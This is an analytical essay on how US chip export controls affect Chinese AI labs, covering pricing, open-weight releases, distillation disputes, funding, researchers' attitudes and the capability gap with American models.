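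DeepSeek told customers that it was changing its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", and the peak rates fit that explanation. They apply on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, when Chinese offices are busy. The American working day falls outside those hours, so American customers pay half the peak rate, at times when many Chinese customers aren't using the chips. But the off-peak price also more than doubled, which a shortage can't fully explain unless demand from abroad keeps the chips busy all night. DeepSeek had been charging very little, and Bloomberg had reported that it was preparing for a stock listing.

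On 19 July, days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot paused new consumer subscriptions because requests over the previous 48 hours had nearly filled its computing clusters. It promised to keep all its existing capacity for current subscribers and to reopen gradually as it added more, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* reports that the company also split its subscription into general and programming plans to spread the load more evenly. By October its plans cost $19 to $199 a month abroad, and K3's API price was $15 per million output tokens, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. That API price is nearly four times V4-Pro's peak price but well below the $50 that Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5 in August.

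American labs also ration use. Anthropic, which can buy any chip it can afford, introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025. A popular launch can overwhelm any company, and no lab wants to pay for chips that stand idle most of the year. The controls matter more afterwards, because an American lab can sign a contract for more Nvidia chips and raise its limits, while a Chinese lab has to find chips it is allowed to use or make do with slower ones. Demand explains why Moonshot stopped taking new customers in July, and the controls help explain why Chinese companies have had the same trouble since 2024.

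### Letting other companies supply the chips

Eight days after it stopped taking subscribers, Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights for anyone to download. This makes sense for a company without enough chips, because cloud companies in the United States or Europe can then run the model on their own Nvidia hardware and sell access to it. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing weights unlocks "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". The US controls don't prevent this, because the chips stay with companies that are allowed to own them.

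DeepSeek gives up revenue by releasing its models under a licence that lets companies use them for free. It earns nothing from a bank that runs V4 on the bank's own servers, and makes money only from customers who use DeepSeek's service. A lab with plenty of chips would lose more by giving its model away, because it could have served companies like the bank itself.

Z.ai told its shareholders that a model needs wide distribution to get feedback from real tasks. Outside users find faults, write software for the model and publish adapted versions. But when another company runs the model, Z.ai doesn't see what users ask or where the answers fail, so it learns more from its own service. Before it released GLM-5.3-Flash, it offered the model under a false name on two popular developer platforms, where users processed more than 62 trillion word pieces in six days. That is about 10 trillion a day,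 the top of Ryan Cunningham's estimated range for DeepSeek's entire paid demand. Z.ai could collect data on this use without publishing any weights.

Attention probably matters more to the labs than feedback. In one week in July, Chinese companies made all five of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models, according to Fortune (2026). The American start-up Cursor built one of its programming models on Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for simpler work. Few American companies would have tried a model from a little-known Beijing start-up if they had to send the start-up their data, but public weights let them run the model themselves.

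The labs also give reasons for releasing models openly that have nothing to do with chips. Matt White heard that open releases help them recruit researchers and earn respect abroad. The leader of one lab told Kevin Xu's group that publishing keeps his researchers honest, because outsiders can check whether a model is as good as they say. Beijing praises open source, and the premier, Li Qiang, mentioned it in his annual address in March, but Interconnected reports that the labs did not feel they had to publish to please the government.

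*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, leaves open whether China's preference for open models is a strategy or an adaptation to necessity. Chan thinks the controls make open release more attractive but do not fully explain it. Meta, for example, had more chips than almost anyone when it released the first Llama weights in 2023. Within China, ByteDance is among the companies best supplied with chips and keeps its main models closed, which fits the idea that scarcity encourages openness. But Alibaba is also well supplied and has published nearly 400 models. It sells cloud computing, so it can profit when other companies adopt Qwen and rent servers to run it.

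### The trillion-parameter line

During 2026 the labs began to disagree about how large a model they should give away. Some told Xu's group in spring that publishing a model with a trillion parameters or more was a waste, because nobody can run one on a personal computer. They preferred to keep such models on their own servers and charge for access. Others believed that publishing a model of that size proved a lab belonged among the leaders. Xu noticed that the labs most committed to this second view belonged to large conglomerates, which could pay for chips with money from their other businesses.

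The first group's argument is weaker than it sounds, because hosting companies supply the extra chips and can easily run a trillion-parameter model that doesn't fit on a laptop. The real objection is probably that a hosting company with better hardware could undercut the lab's own service. An engineer at Z.ai told White that the company's sales staff were quietly resisting how much his team published, although Z.ai, now a listed company, has publicly promised to keep releasing models.

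Most labs compromise by publishing some models and charging for others. Alibaba keeps its strongest Qwen models behind a paid API, and MiniMax does the same with its Hailuo video generator. DeepSeek and Moonshot, by contrast, have published V4-Pro and K3, which are both well above the threshold. Neither company has a conglomerate behind it, so they are important exceptions to Xu's pattern. Most Chinese start-ups are short of chips, which pushes them towards publishing their models, but they are also short of money, which pushes them towards charging.

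### What a lab gains from distillation

To distil a stronger model, a lab sends it many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar text. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make small versions of large ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of service.

The saving is largest in post-training. A lab that trains its model through reinforcement learning must have the model attempt each problem many times. If the model solves a hard problem once in 20 attempts, the lab needs about 20 attempts to get one good solution for it to learn from. If a stronger model solves the same problem four times out of five, the lab needs only one or two attempts from that model. The stronger model's answers can also replace examples that skilled people would otherwise write.

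A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. If each answer had 2,000 word pieces, the total would be 46 billion. At Claude Fable 5's price of $50 per million, that would cost $2.3 million, or about 10 cents an answer. Nobody could hire experts to write 23 million answers for that. Training a model of K3's size on all of it once would take

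6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (46 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²² FLOPs

which is only about a thousandth of the estimated compute for K3's pre-training.

That small fraction also shows that distillation does not replace pre-training. A lab without the chips to pre-train a large model gains less from training on another model's good answers. Distillation also tends to bring a lab's model close to the one it copies, but not past it.

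### The allegations and the replies

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September Anthropic gave a much higher figure for Moonshot, and OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI normally hides this reasoning, partly because another lab could learn a lot from it.

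Both companies are in a good position to know who uses their services, but outsiders can't check their figures. They also compete with the labs they accuse, and they gain if Washington treats the practice as theft. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned. Some may have come from engineers using Claude to write code or comparing it with their own model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would give about 300 million word pieces by the same assumption as above, too few to explain much about a model trained on more than 30 trillion.

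DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in a 2025 *Nature* paper about its R1 reasoning model. It said it had trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added answers from OpenAI's models, though it admitted that some of the web pages contained them. This answer covers pre-training, where distillation matters least. Moonshot did not immediately respond when Reuters asked in November about its use of American models.

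Nathan Lambert said "distillation attacks" is "a horrible term for what is happening right now". White argues that banning distillation would hurt Americans at least as much as Chinese labs, because American companies use the Chinese open models built with it. In April, a House committee approved a bill to restrict foreign companies from distilling American models. White has a point about the companies that use these models, but other companies paid to develop Claude and GPT, and he does not explain how they would recover that money.

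### What tighter safeguards changed

OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences slowed Chinese labs in 2026, according to people who spoke to Reuters. One person familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had delayed its work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were good enough to be attractive alternatives. Another person partly blamed the safeguards for Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.5. Both accounts are anonymous, but they suggest that distillation had been saving the labs significant time. They also show that safeguards at one or two companies have limited effect, since a lab can switch to the next-best model that is less well protected.

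Reuters described the ability to build competitive models at much lower cost as a key advantage of Chinese labs that both the safeguards and the new chip rule threaten (The Business Times). The two problems make each other worse. Z.ai told shareholders that it increasingly makes its own training data by having one model write solutions and another review and test them, keeping only those that pass. This method needs no American model, but it takes a lot of compute, which the November 2026 rule made harder to rent.

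A lab that was behind would be tempted to distil the leader's models, training its own on their answers, even if it had all the chips it wanted, because those answers are cheap and good. Labs therefore distil for market reasons, and the export controls make distillation more valuable to them.

### DeepSeek: one goal and a first outside investment

DeepSeek has responded to the chip shortage by doing little besides research. Liang Wenfeng told investors in May that his company cared only about work that raises the intelligence of its models. He also dismissed world models, which learn to predict how physical surroundings change, as irrelevant to his goal. ChinaTalk reports that the company considered closing its consumer products last year but kept them because their users were loyal. DeepSeek's business team had fewer than ten people in April.

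A lab with few chips can't run many side projects, so the controls probably strengthen this discipline. But they don't explain what the lab focuses on, which follows from a view Liang would presumably hold even with ten times as many chips. He believes that once AI is intelligent enough, useful products will be easy to make, and that companies that build products around today's models will soon have to start again.

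Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* that DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Liang put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan raised, and outsiders paid the other 30 billion for roughly 7.5 per cent of the company, so he got money for chips while giving up almost no control.

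DeepSeek has some revenue. Liang said most of it comes from business customers, and mentioned hundreds of millions of dollars for this year as a hypothetical figure. The service was cheap to run even in 2025. In February of that year, DeepSeek calculated that one day's use would bring in $562,027 if everyone paid the full price for R1, while renting the chips would cost about $87,000. At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent only about 1,800 H800s for the day. ChinaTalk treats the $562,027 as actual earnings, but DeepSeek called it theoretical because many people used its models free or at lower prices.

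The main reason to raise money was therefore to build larger models, not to serve today's customers. Larger models need far more chips than a hedge fund's profits can comfortably buy. The controls raise the price of that compute, but OpenAI and Anthropic also need outside money, and far more of it. Accounts of DeepSeek's next step conflict. According to ChinaTalk, Liang again postponed a stock listing when he paused a new funding round because the record of the meeting had leaked. In mid-August, Bloomberg still described DeepSeek as raising money and preparing to list, possibly this year.

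### Alibaba and ByteDance: chips of their own

The largest companies can make up for part of the shortage by paying to develop their own chips. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, designs AI accelerators. In September 2025 Chinese state television showed one with 96 gigabytes of memory, as much as Nvidia's H20. Reuters reported in February 2026 that ByteDance was designing an inference chip and negotiating with Samsung to manufacture it. ByteDance reportedly wanted at least 100,000 of the chips that year, and the talks also covered supplies of memory, which was scarce worldwide. ByteDance called the report inaccurate without saying how.

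A start-up could hardly develop its own chip. Doing so takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it pays off only if the company can keep a huge number of the chips in use. ByteDance's Doubao had 226 million monthly users at the end of 2025, and its video apps need accelerators as well. Samsung also has more reason to reserve memory for a customer of that size than for a lab with a few hundred employees.

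Google has designed its own AI chips since the 2010s, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta followed, though none of them faced export controls. Alibaba announced its first AI chip in 2019, three years before the US rules. These projects began because large companies have good reasons to avoid paying Nvidia's prices, but the controls made the Chinese ones more urgent. A company that can buy GB300s can wait until its own chip is competitive, whereas Alibaba and ByteDance can use even a mediocre one.

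### Start-ups: stock listings and foreign customers

Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised about $558 million. MiniMax followed the next day and raised $619 million. Moonshot has stayed private. It raised $3.9 billion in the six months to spring 2026, most recently at a valuation of $20 billion, and was considering a Hong Kong listing.

Z.ai's accounts show its need for money. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier, but it spent 2,131 million yuan on research and development. Its gross profit covered about an eighth of that spending. Investors still valued the company at $95 billion by June, more than 300 times its annual revenue at the first-half rate. Rivals' releases can also lower a listed start-up's share price. When DeepSeek published the preview of V4 in April, shares in Z.ai and MiniMax each fell by more than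 9 per cent, Fortune (2026) reported.

The chip controls make research more expensive, but restrictions on investment better explain why companies choose to list in Hong Kong. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has barred Americans from investing in many Chinese companies that develop advanced AI. In April 2026, according to White, China's planning agency also told Moonshot, ByteDance and others to refuse American money unless they had permission. Companies that can't raise American venture capital have to find other investors, and listing on a stock exchange is one way to do that.

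Start-ups look abroad for revenue mainly because Chinese customers pay little. Luong notes that people in China are less willing to pay for software, and the price war that DeepSeek began in 2024 made this worse. Z.ai raised its prices in April but spared its Chinese customers, which suggests it thinks foreigners will pay more. MiniMax earned over 70 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 outside mainland China, according to its listing documents. Programmers and technology companies are the obvious customers, but one lab told Xu's group that it was also selling AI to a large chicken and egg farm in a developing country, by going directly to the chief executive.

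A lab would want these customers however many chips it had, but the shortage affects which ones it can keep. Customers who pay by the token can switch to another company's model in minutes or, if the model is open-weight, keep using it through another host. In July, Moonshot had to stop taking subscribers for a while, although people still wanted its product.

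## Do Chinese researchers resent the controls, and do they see a race with the United States?

Chinese AI researchers badly want more Nvidia chips, but those who have met foreign visitors seldom sounded angry with the United States for withholding them. Executives and people close to the government complain more openly. Researchers compare their models with American ones all the time, but they mostly fear competition from other Chinese labs. Nearly everyone who has spoken about this had a reason to be careful about what they said, and there seems to be no published survey of researchers at the main labs.

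### The lab tour of spring 2026

Much of what outsiders know about these researchers' attitudes comes from a single trip. From 26 April to 4 May 2026, about ten writers and AI researchers, most of them American or British, visited labs in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen as the companies' guests. Kevin Xu estimates in Interconnected that he talked to people from roughly 85 per cent of China's leading labs. But Lingua Sinica points out that the group usually met only a few people at each company.

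The companies monitored the conversations. In Shao's podcast interview *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, Lambert said that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in, with more at Alibaba, and that some researchers had their managers in the room. He thought the companies had agreed to the visits because they were trying hard to win over Western audiences. Xu's group did not ask its hosts about smuggled chips because it did not want to be "naughty guests".

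The Beijing News, a Chinese newspaper, presented the tour as proof to foreign experts that China could innovate. According to Lingua Sinica, the newspaper quoted an anonymous person the group had met, who called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. The person also hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would notice and adopt them. Hosts who saw the visit as marketing were unlikely to use it to attack the visitors' government.

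The travellers' reports are also only partly independent, because the travellers sat in many of the same meetings and read one another's drafts. Some had professional ties to protect. White had been hosting Chinese researchers at software conferences for years, and Lambert says he wants to build a coalition of technical people across the two countries. When critics objected to how he had approached his visit to China, Lambert answered that nobody is let in without being polite, and that people discuss sensitive matters only with someone they already know. That is fair, but it means the first visit produces the least candid answers.

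Lambert revised one of his main impressions, that researchers said little about how AI might affect society because of their "extreme humility". On 7 May he corrected the passage in Interconnects to say that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should be organised. If he is right, we can infer little about what they think from their silence on political subjects.

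Lambert had written that Chinese labs felt more like an ecosystem than like "battling tribes". A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs disagreed in a comment on Interconnects, saying that tribalism between the labs was real and that people might not have wanted to show it to a visitor. Nobody can check who the reader is, but if researchers did hide their rivalries from Lambert, they could just as easily have hidden any resentment of the United States.

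### The leaked transcript

Liang Wenfeng's talk to DeepSeek's investors has the advantage that he did not expect the public to read it. A PDF of the transcript spread across the Chinese internet on the night of 22 July 2026, two months after the meeting, although 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a Chinese news summary, says that fragments had circulated in AI and investment circles for a month. The meeting lasted three hours and 44 minutes. 李 and 温 report that Liang spoke for about two and a half hours and then took questions.

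The text, a speech-recognition transcript that an AI tidied up, has serious defects. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 published it as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), with a warning that the transcript does not separate the speakers and that the editors had not heard the recording. A remark that newspapers attribute to Liang could therefore be an investor's. Names are also unreliable. Liang appears to discuss the price of "V3.2 Flash", although DeepSeek uses the name Flash for a version of V4. Editors have added other mistakes. A summary on 虎嗅网 gives about 20,000 chips as the total for all of China, but Liang said that was how many DeepSeek had. People who read only English depend on extracts, such as The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which is a selection despite its title because the publishers found parts of the text sensitive.

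The meeting almost certainly took place much as the transcript describes. Bloomberg could not verify the document, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. But an investor in DeepSeek vouched for the contents, and Liang paused a funding round partly out of frustration over the reports. A forgery might also have angered him, but he could have said the transcript was fake.

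The transcript is good evidence of Liang's general outlook, but not of his exact words. He was also trying to raise money, in a round whose investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national AI fund through which Beijing supports the industry. Patriotic remarks about Chinese chips would have appealed to the fund, and confidence about catching up would have appealed to all the investors.

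### Who complains about the controls?

The researchers on the tour described the chip shortage as a practical problem. Lambert reports in Interconnects that they were desperate for more Nvidia chips and would obviously buy them if they could. He also writes that the cut-throat geopolitical talk familiar to Americans "hasn't permeated them at all". Afra Wang, the only member of the group who had grown up in China, describes hearing the same hunger for Nvidia chips in *Mandate of AI*.

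Some of the annoyance they did express was about Chinese policy. A founder told Wang that companies had to buy Huawei's chips but that his did not use them. Lambert told Shao he had heard much the same from labs with few customers to serve, which buy Huawei chips because officials tell them to and then leave them idle. US export controls, meanwhile, keep these labs from buying the chips they do want.

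Liang was more direct before DeepSeek became famous. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 暗涌Waves, which MR Online later translated, he said that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips and had never been money.

That is a complaint, but Liang did not dwell on American motives. In the same interview he blamed China's position more on its own habits, saying the real gap was between original work and imitation. By May 2026 he was telling investors that DeepSeek lacked both the money and the chips for the largest models.

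State media have been more hostile. In August 2025, when the United States was again allowing H20 sales to China, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that the chip was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and that consumers could choose not to buy it. Chinese technology companies kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips, including the H200 when it became available. Either their engineers did not share this hostility or they needed the chips too much to act on it.

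The clearest grievances come from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin talked there with people from companies and others close to the government, and found that export controls and Entity List designations had replaced tariffs as their main complaint. Graylin and colleagues list what the Chinese side wanted from Washington, in order of how often and how strongly people asked for it:

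- **Removal from restriction lists.** This was the most frequent request. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations that they considered unjustified. Nobody asked for Huawei's removal, because the company has accepted that its listing is permanent.
- **Access to TSMC.** People thought Washington more likely to let Chinese designers use the Taiwanese chipmaker's factories than to let China buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They expected usable Chinese versions of those machines in about five years.
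- **Joint investment.** Some offered to invest alongside Americans in the United States and in AI infrastructure in developing countries.
- **Restraint by both sides.** Beijing was willing to press Chinese companies to compete less aggressively abroad.

The same people doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. That sounds more like resentment than anything the lab visitors reported. But observers expected Trump and Xi to meet on 24 September, and a conversation with an American think-tank fellow was a convenient way to send Washington a list of requests. Negotiators usually raise grievances that the other side can easily settle, and Graylin's contacts described delisting that way. Their anger may be real, but the ranking partly reflects what they thought they could get.

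Executives also have a different problem from researchers. A researcher who cannot get a chip runs a smaller experiment, but a company on a US government list may lose foreign customers, suppliers and investors that have nothing to do with chips, because everyone can see that Washington regards it as a danger. The head of a company trying to expand abroad therefore probably minds the controls more than a doctoral student trying to finish a training run does.

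### What odds did Chinese AI leaders give themselves?

On 10 January 2026 Tsinghua University and Zhipu (Z.ai) held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next. The moderator of a panel, Li Guangmi, asked for the probability that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Foreign news reports made the answers sound uniformly gloomy. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) said that officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu had given China only a slim chance. The translation in ChinaTalk shows that they disagreed:

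| Speaker | Answer | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | "Quite high" | China quickly copies and improves what others have proved possible, but needs better chipmaking machines, business customers who pay and more people willing to take risks |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | 20 per cent | The United States has 10 to 100 times as much compute and spends much more of it on new research |
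| Yang Qiang, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | No number, but optimistic | China started late on the internet too, and then produced WeChat |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | No number | Chinese company labs are behind in research, but young researchers are bolder and conditions are improving |

Yao was therefore optimistic, and he sounds more so in a second translation, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, where he calls a Chinese lead "highly likely". Sources also differ on Lin's answer. Liu's CNN analysis, *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent". Both translations of the discussion have him say 20 per cent and add that this is already optimistic, so 20 per cent is probably the correct figure.

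Tang was gloomiest in his speech earlier that day, when he said that some people thought Chinese models had overtaken American ones but the gap "might still be widening". He explained that Chinese labs did well among open models, but that this comparison left out most of the best American models, which were closed. Geopolitechs reports a much weaker claim, that the gap may not have narrowed. Still, Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that the speakers agreed Chinese developers had had a strong 2025.

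Lin's 20 per cent is less pessimistic than the headlines suggested. If five American labs shared the other 80 per cent equally, each would have a 16 per cent chance of leading the world. On that assumption, Lin gave the whole of China slightly better odds than one American lab. That is a poor outlook for a country with at least eight serious developers, but it suggests Lin did not think the contest was over.

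He also seemed at ease with it. When Li asked whether the growing gap in compute frightened him, Lin said that people in this field needed a strong heart, and that he could accept not being the best in the world if his models solved real problems. He wondered whether having less compute might even help. Rich labs waste chips on models that turn out useless, he said, while poor ones have to design software and hardware to fit each other. He regretted missing one chance to do this. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him what kind of model they should plan for in three years' time, and he replied that he didn't know whether he would still be working there. He was still there three years later, and models still had the same basic design.

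An unnamed analyst suggested to Semafor that the speakers were really lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200. The timing fits, since Trump had announced in December that he would allow the sales and Beijing was still deciding whether to let the chips in. Li closed the panel by calling for more money and compute for young researchers, and Tang asked the government for better conditions.

Other details suggest that the speakers meant what they said. None of the four mentioned the H200 or blamed Washington when they answered the question about the odds, although Tang's company had been on the Entity List for a year. Lin called it a dangerous question and said that people weren't supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion. Tang had even more reason to sound confident, because Zhipu's shares had started trading in Hong Kong two days earlier and its investors would not want to hear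 that the American lead might be growing. The shortage was real, though the speakers may have emphasised it for Beijing to hear.

### Is Liang racing?

Liang sounds more as if he sees a race. He told investors that DeepSeek was about 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and aimed to cut the gap to between three and six months, according to Yicai Global. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes this as an attempt to rewrite the story of AI competition between China and the United States.

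The goal is ambitious. If DeepSeek is 15 months behind and wants to be four and a half months behind in two years, it would have to make as much progress in 24 months as American companies make in 34.5. It would need to advance more than 1.4 times as fast as they do, with a small fraction of their chips.

ChinaTalk notes that Liang uses phrases such as "historic mission" to explain how China will escape its dependence on foreign hardware, and concludes that he has more or less settled into the role of national champion. In the summary on 虎嗅网, he speaks of a "historic opportunity" to replace foreign chips. These could be different passages or different readings of the same one, but "mission" sounds more like a duty to the country than "opportunity", which a businessman might mention to any investor. He had reason to use either phrase, since the investors included a state fund. He also said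 that the government wouldn't give DeepSeek a cent if it failed, though ChinaTalk advises readers not to take this literally.

He seems less hurried than his goal implies. ChinaTalk writes that he doesn't sound as if he is racing against time, and that a company that is behind has an interest in hoping for a long race. But 凤凰网 reports that he named cost, time and user experience, in that order, as the three things that will decide the competition between leading models. He said a delay of a few months could change the result completely.

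Those remarks are compatible if Liang sees AI as a market in which companies compete over each new generation and none wins permanently. He told the investors that if AI came to make up a tenth of the economy, history would abandon anyone who tried to keep the benefits to himself. He expects American models to stay ahead for now, while Chinese companies supply AI to the world in large volumes at low prices, as they have with many manufactured goods. A Chinese lab can do very well under that plan without ever having the best model.

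### Rivals at home and Claude at work

Most researchers seem to think even less about a national race. People who work in Chinese AI "simply don't think about the race at all", Wang writes, and almost nobody in the labs believes they are close to Silicon Valley's level. The Chinese who call their country a "near-peer" are mostly scholars of international relations. Wang sees an inferiority complex in the labs. Most of them showed the visitors screenshots of well-known people abroad, such as Elon Musk or Jensen Huang, praising a Chinese model. Hardly anyone mentioned China's advantages, such as its plentiful electricity.

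Wang overstates the point, because researchers who collect American praise are watching the Americans. Almost every lab makes programming a priority, and Wang traces this partly to the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic. One researcher told Lingua Sinica about relying on Western evaluators to judge new models, because Chinese tests had a reputation for being unreliable. But the visitors heard no one say they expected to overtake the United States soon, or describe the work as a service to the nation.

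ByteDance is the rival that researchers fear. Interconnects, Interconnected and Wang all report this, and hosts have no obvious reason to invent it to please foreigners. ByteDance has more money and chips than any start-up, and its chatbot, Doubao, had 345 million monthly users by spring 2026. Researchers respect DeepSeek rather than fear it. Lambert heard that it had the best research taste of any Chinese lab, although some researchers found the design of its V4 model more complicated than necessary.

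The chip controls may strengthen this preoccupation with domestic rivals. Chinese labs compete with one another for the country's few good chips, as well as for customers and staff, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products in China. Researchers told Lambert that moving between labs was common. Liang told his investors that keeping his team together was the one thing he could not compromise on, so a better offer from another Chinese lab is a more immediate threat to him than an American competitor.

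The researchers nevertheless routinely use American products at work. All the developers Lambert asked mentioned writing software with Anthropic's Claude, which is not officially available in China, while few mentioned OpenAI's Codex. They reach Claude through what Wang calls "transfer stations", intermediaries who pass their requests on. Lingua Sinica reported on a technician who gave Claude instructions in English instead of Chinese.

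Anthropic has publicly supported the chip controls, and Lambert told Shao that the company promotes a very aggressive view of China. Researchers who go to some trouble to use its product every day evidently don't let politics decide which tools they work with. This habit is better evidence of pragmatism than polite conversation with visitors, because it began before the visitors came. It doesn't show that the researchers like Anthropic, though, since someone who resents the American lead and wants to end it also has good reason to use the best American tool.

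### What do they think they are building?

People who see AI as a race often believe the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Some of them think the first company or country to build it would gain a lead that nobody else could close, so arriving six months late could be a disaster.

The Chinese researchers the visitors met had a more modest idea of AGI. Several people at different labs gave Xu almost the same definition: "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" They said it cheerfully and told him they would then find something else to do. A screen in Z.ai's showroom permanently puts the company's progress towards AGI at 42 per cent, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Graylin and colleagues also found that Chinese labs think of AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", and as one long-term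 goal among several. Many companies could build that kind of AI, just as many build cars, and the second lab to do so would lose some sales.

Their bosses aim higher. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, quoted his company's own model when he told the January conference that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. 李 and 温 describe Liang's detailed plan, in which models learned to reason step by step in 2025 and are learning to act as agents in 2026. Next they must learn continuously from their work, as an employee does. A model that can do this could then develop its own successor, and only after that would AI move into robots that do housework or care for elderly people.

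Liang, the founder of DeepSeek, puts self-improvement before robots, as many Americans do. This does not fit the usual contrast between the two countries. Wang writes that Silicon Valley imagines AI improving itself in a loop, while Chinese thinking favours machines that act in the physical world. Liang calls self-improvement a gradual singularity, so he may not expect a sudden leap, but a lab whose model designs the next model could still pull away from the rest. He therefore has more reason to care who achieves this first than one would guess from the researchers' jokes.

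The travellers give several reasons why the staff say so little about such things. Lambert now points to their education. Xu thinks ordinary researchers in China see little point in spending time on policy because they have no way to influence it. Wang says everyone in the industry understands that the state decides what AI is for. She thinks that when a group of Westerners is taking notes, researchers describe the safest future they can think of, which is one where AI takes their own jobs. All of these reasons could equally explain their silence about export controls.

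### Pragmatism or politeness?

Chinese researchers use Claude, want Nvidia's chips and adapt their models to whatever hardware they have, which is good evidence that they are pragmatic. The evidence that they don't resent the controls is weaker, because it is mainly that they didn't express resentment to foreign guests.

Fear of the authorities cannot fully explain that silence, because Beijing itself condemns the controls and a researcher who criticised Washington would only be repeating the official position. Criticising China's own limits on imports would be much riskier, and the founder who admitted leaving his Huawei chips unused took a bigger risk than one who attacked the Commerce Department. Researchers more likely avoid criticising Washington out of good manners and business interest, since a lab that wants American developers to adopt its models gains nothing by sounding nationalistic.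 Or they may not care much about the politics, as Lambert thinks.

Researchers can adapt to the controls and still resent them. Liang complained about the chip bans in 2024, and in 2026 he was calmly planning around them. Graylin found that the labs now treat the shortage as something to manage, but the people he met still named the controls as their top complaint.

The best way to learn whether researchers resent the controls would be an anonymous survey in Chinese, run by someone without a stake in the answer. It could compare researchers at Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, with those at Moonshot, which has similar ambitions but is not listed. If being singled out causes resentment, Z.ai's researchers should be more resentful. Repeating the survey before and after February 2027, when data centres abroad will need licences to keep serving large Chinese customers, could show whether losing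 chips they already use changes researchers' views. The people who spoke to Reuters in November about Z.ai and Moonshot described delays and plans but did not say how anyone felt.

If the controls had made Chinese researchers hostile to the United States, more of them should be turning down jobs there. A founder told Wang that the best people were still leaving China. But Lambert told Shao that visa problems make it very hard for Chinese researchers to enter the United States, so a fall in the number who go might reflect American visa policy more than hostility among researchers.

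Chinese researchers who work abroad can speak more freely. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, wherever they were based, and described China as an adversary. Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇, not the Tencent scientist whose name is spelled the same way in English), a Chinese researcher at Anthropic, left for Google DeepMind that month. He wrote on his personal website that Anthropic's anti-China statements made up about 40 per cent of his reasons for leaving, and that he thought most of his colleagues there would disagree with the statements.

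## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, so far by months rather than years. On most broad tests in 2026, the best Chinese models matched models that American companies had released four to eight months earlier. Nobody has worked out how much of that gap comes from the controls and how much from money, data and a later start.

### How many months behind?

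Until July 2026, American officials took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot then released Kimi K3, and Fortune reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model that good for another six months.

The longest series of measurements comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind US models on average. The gap was never less than four months, and it was widest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

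Two governments also test Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models when it came out in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

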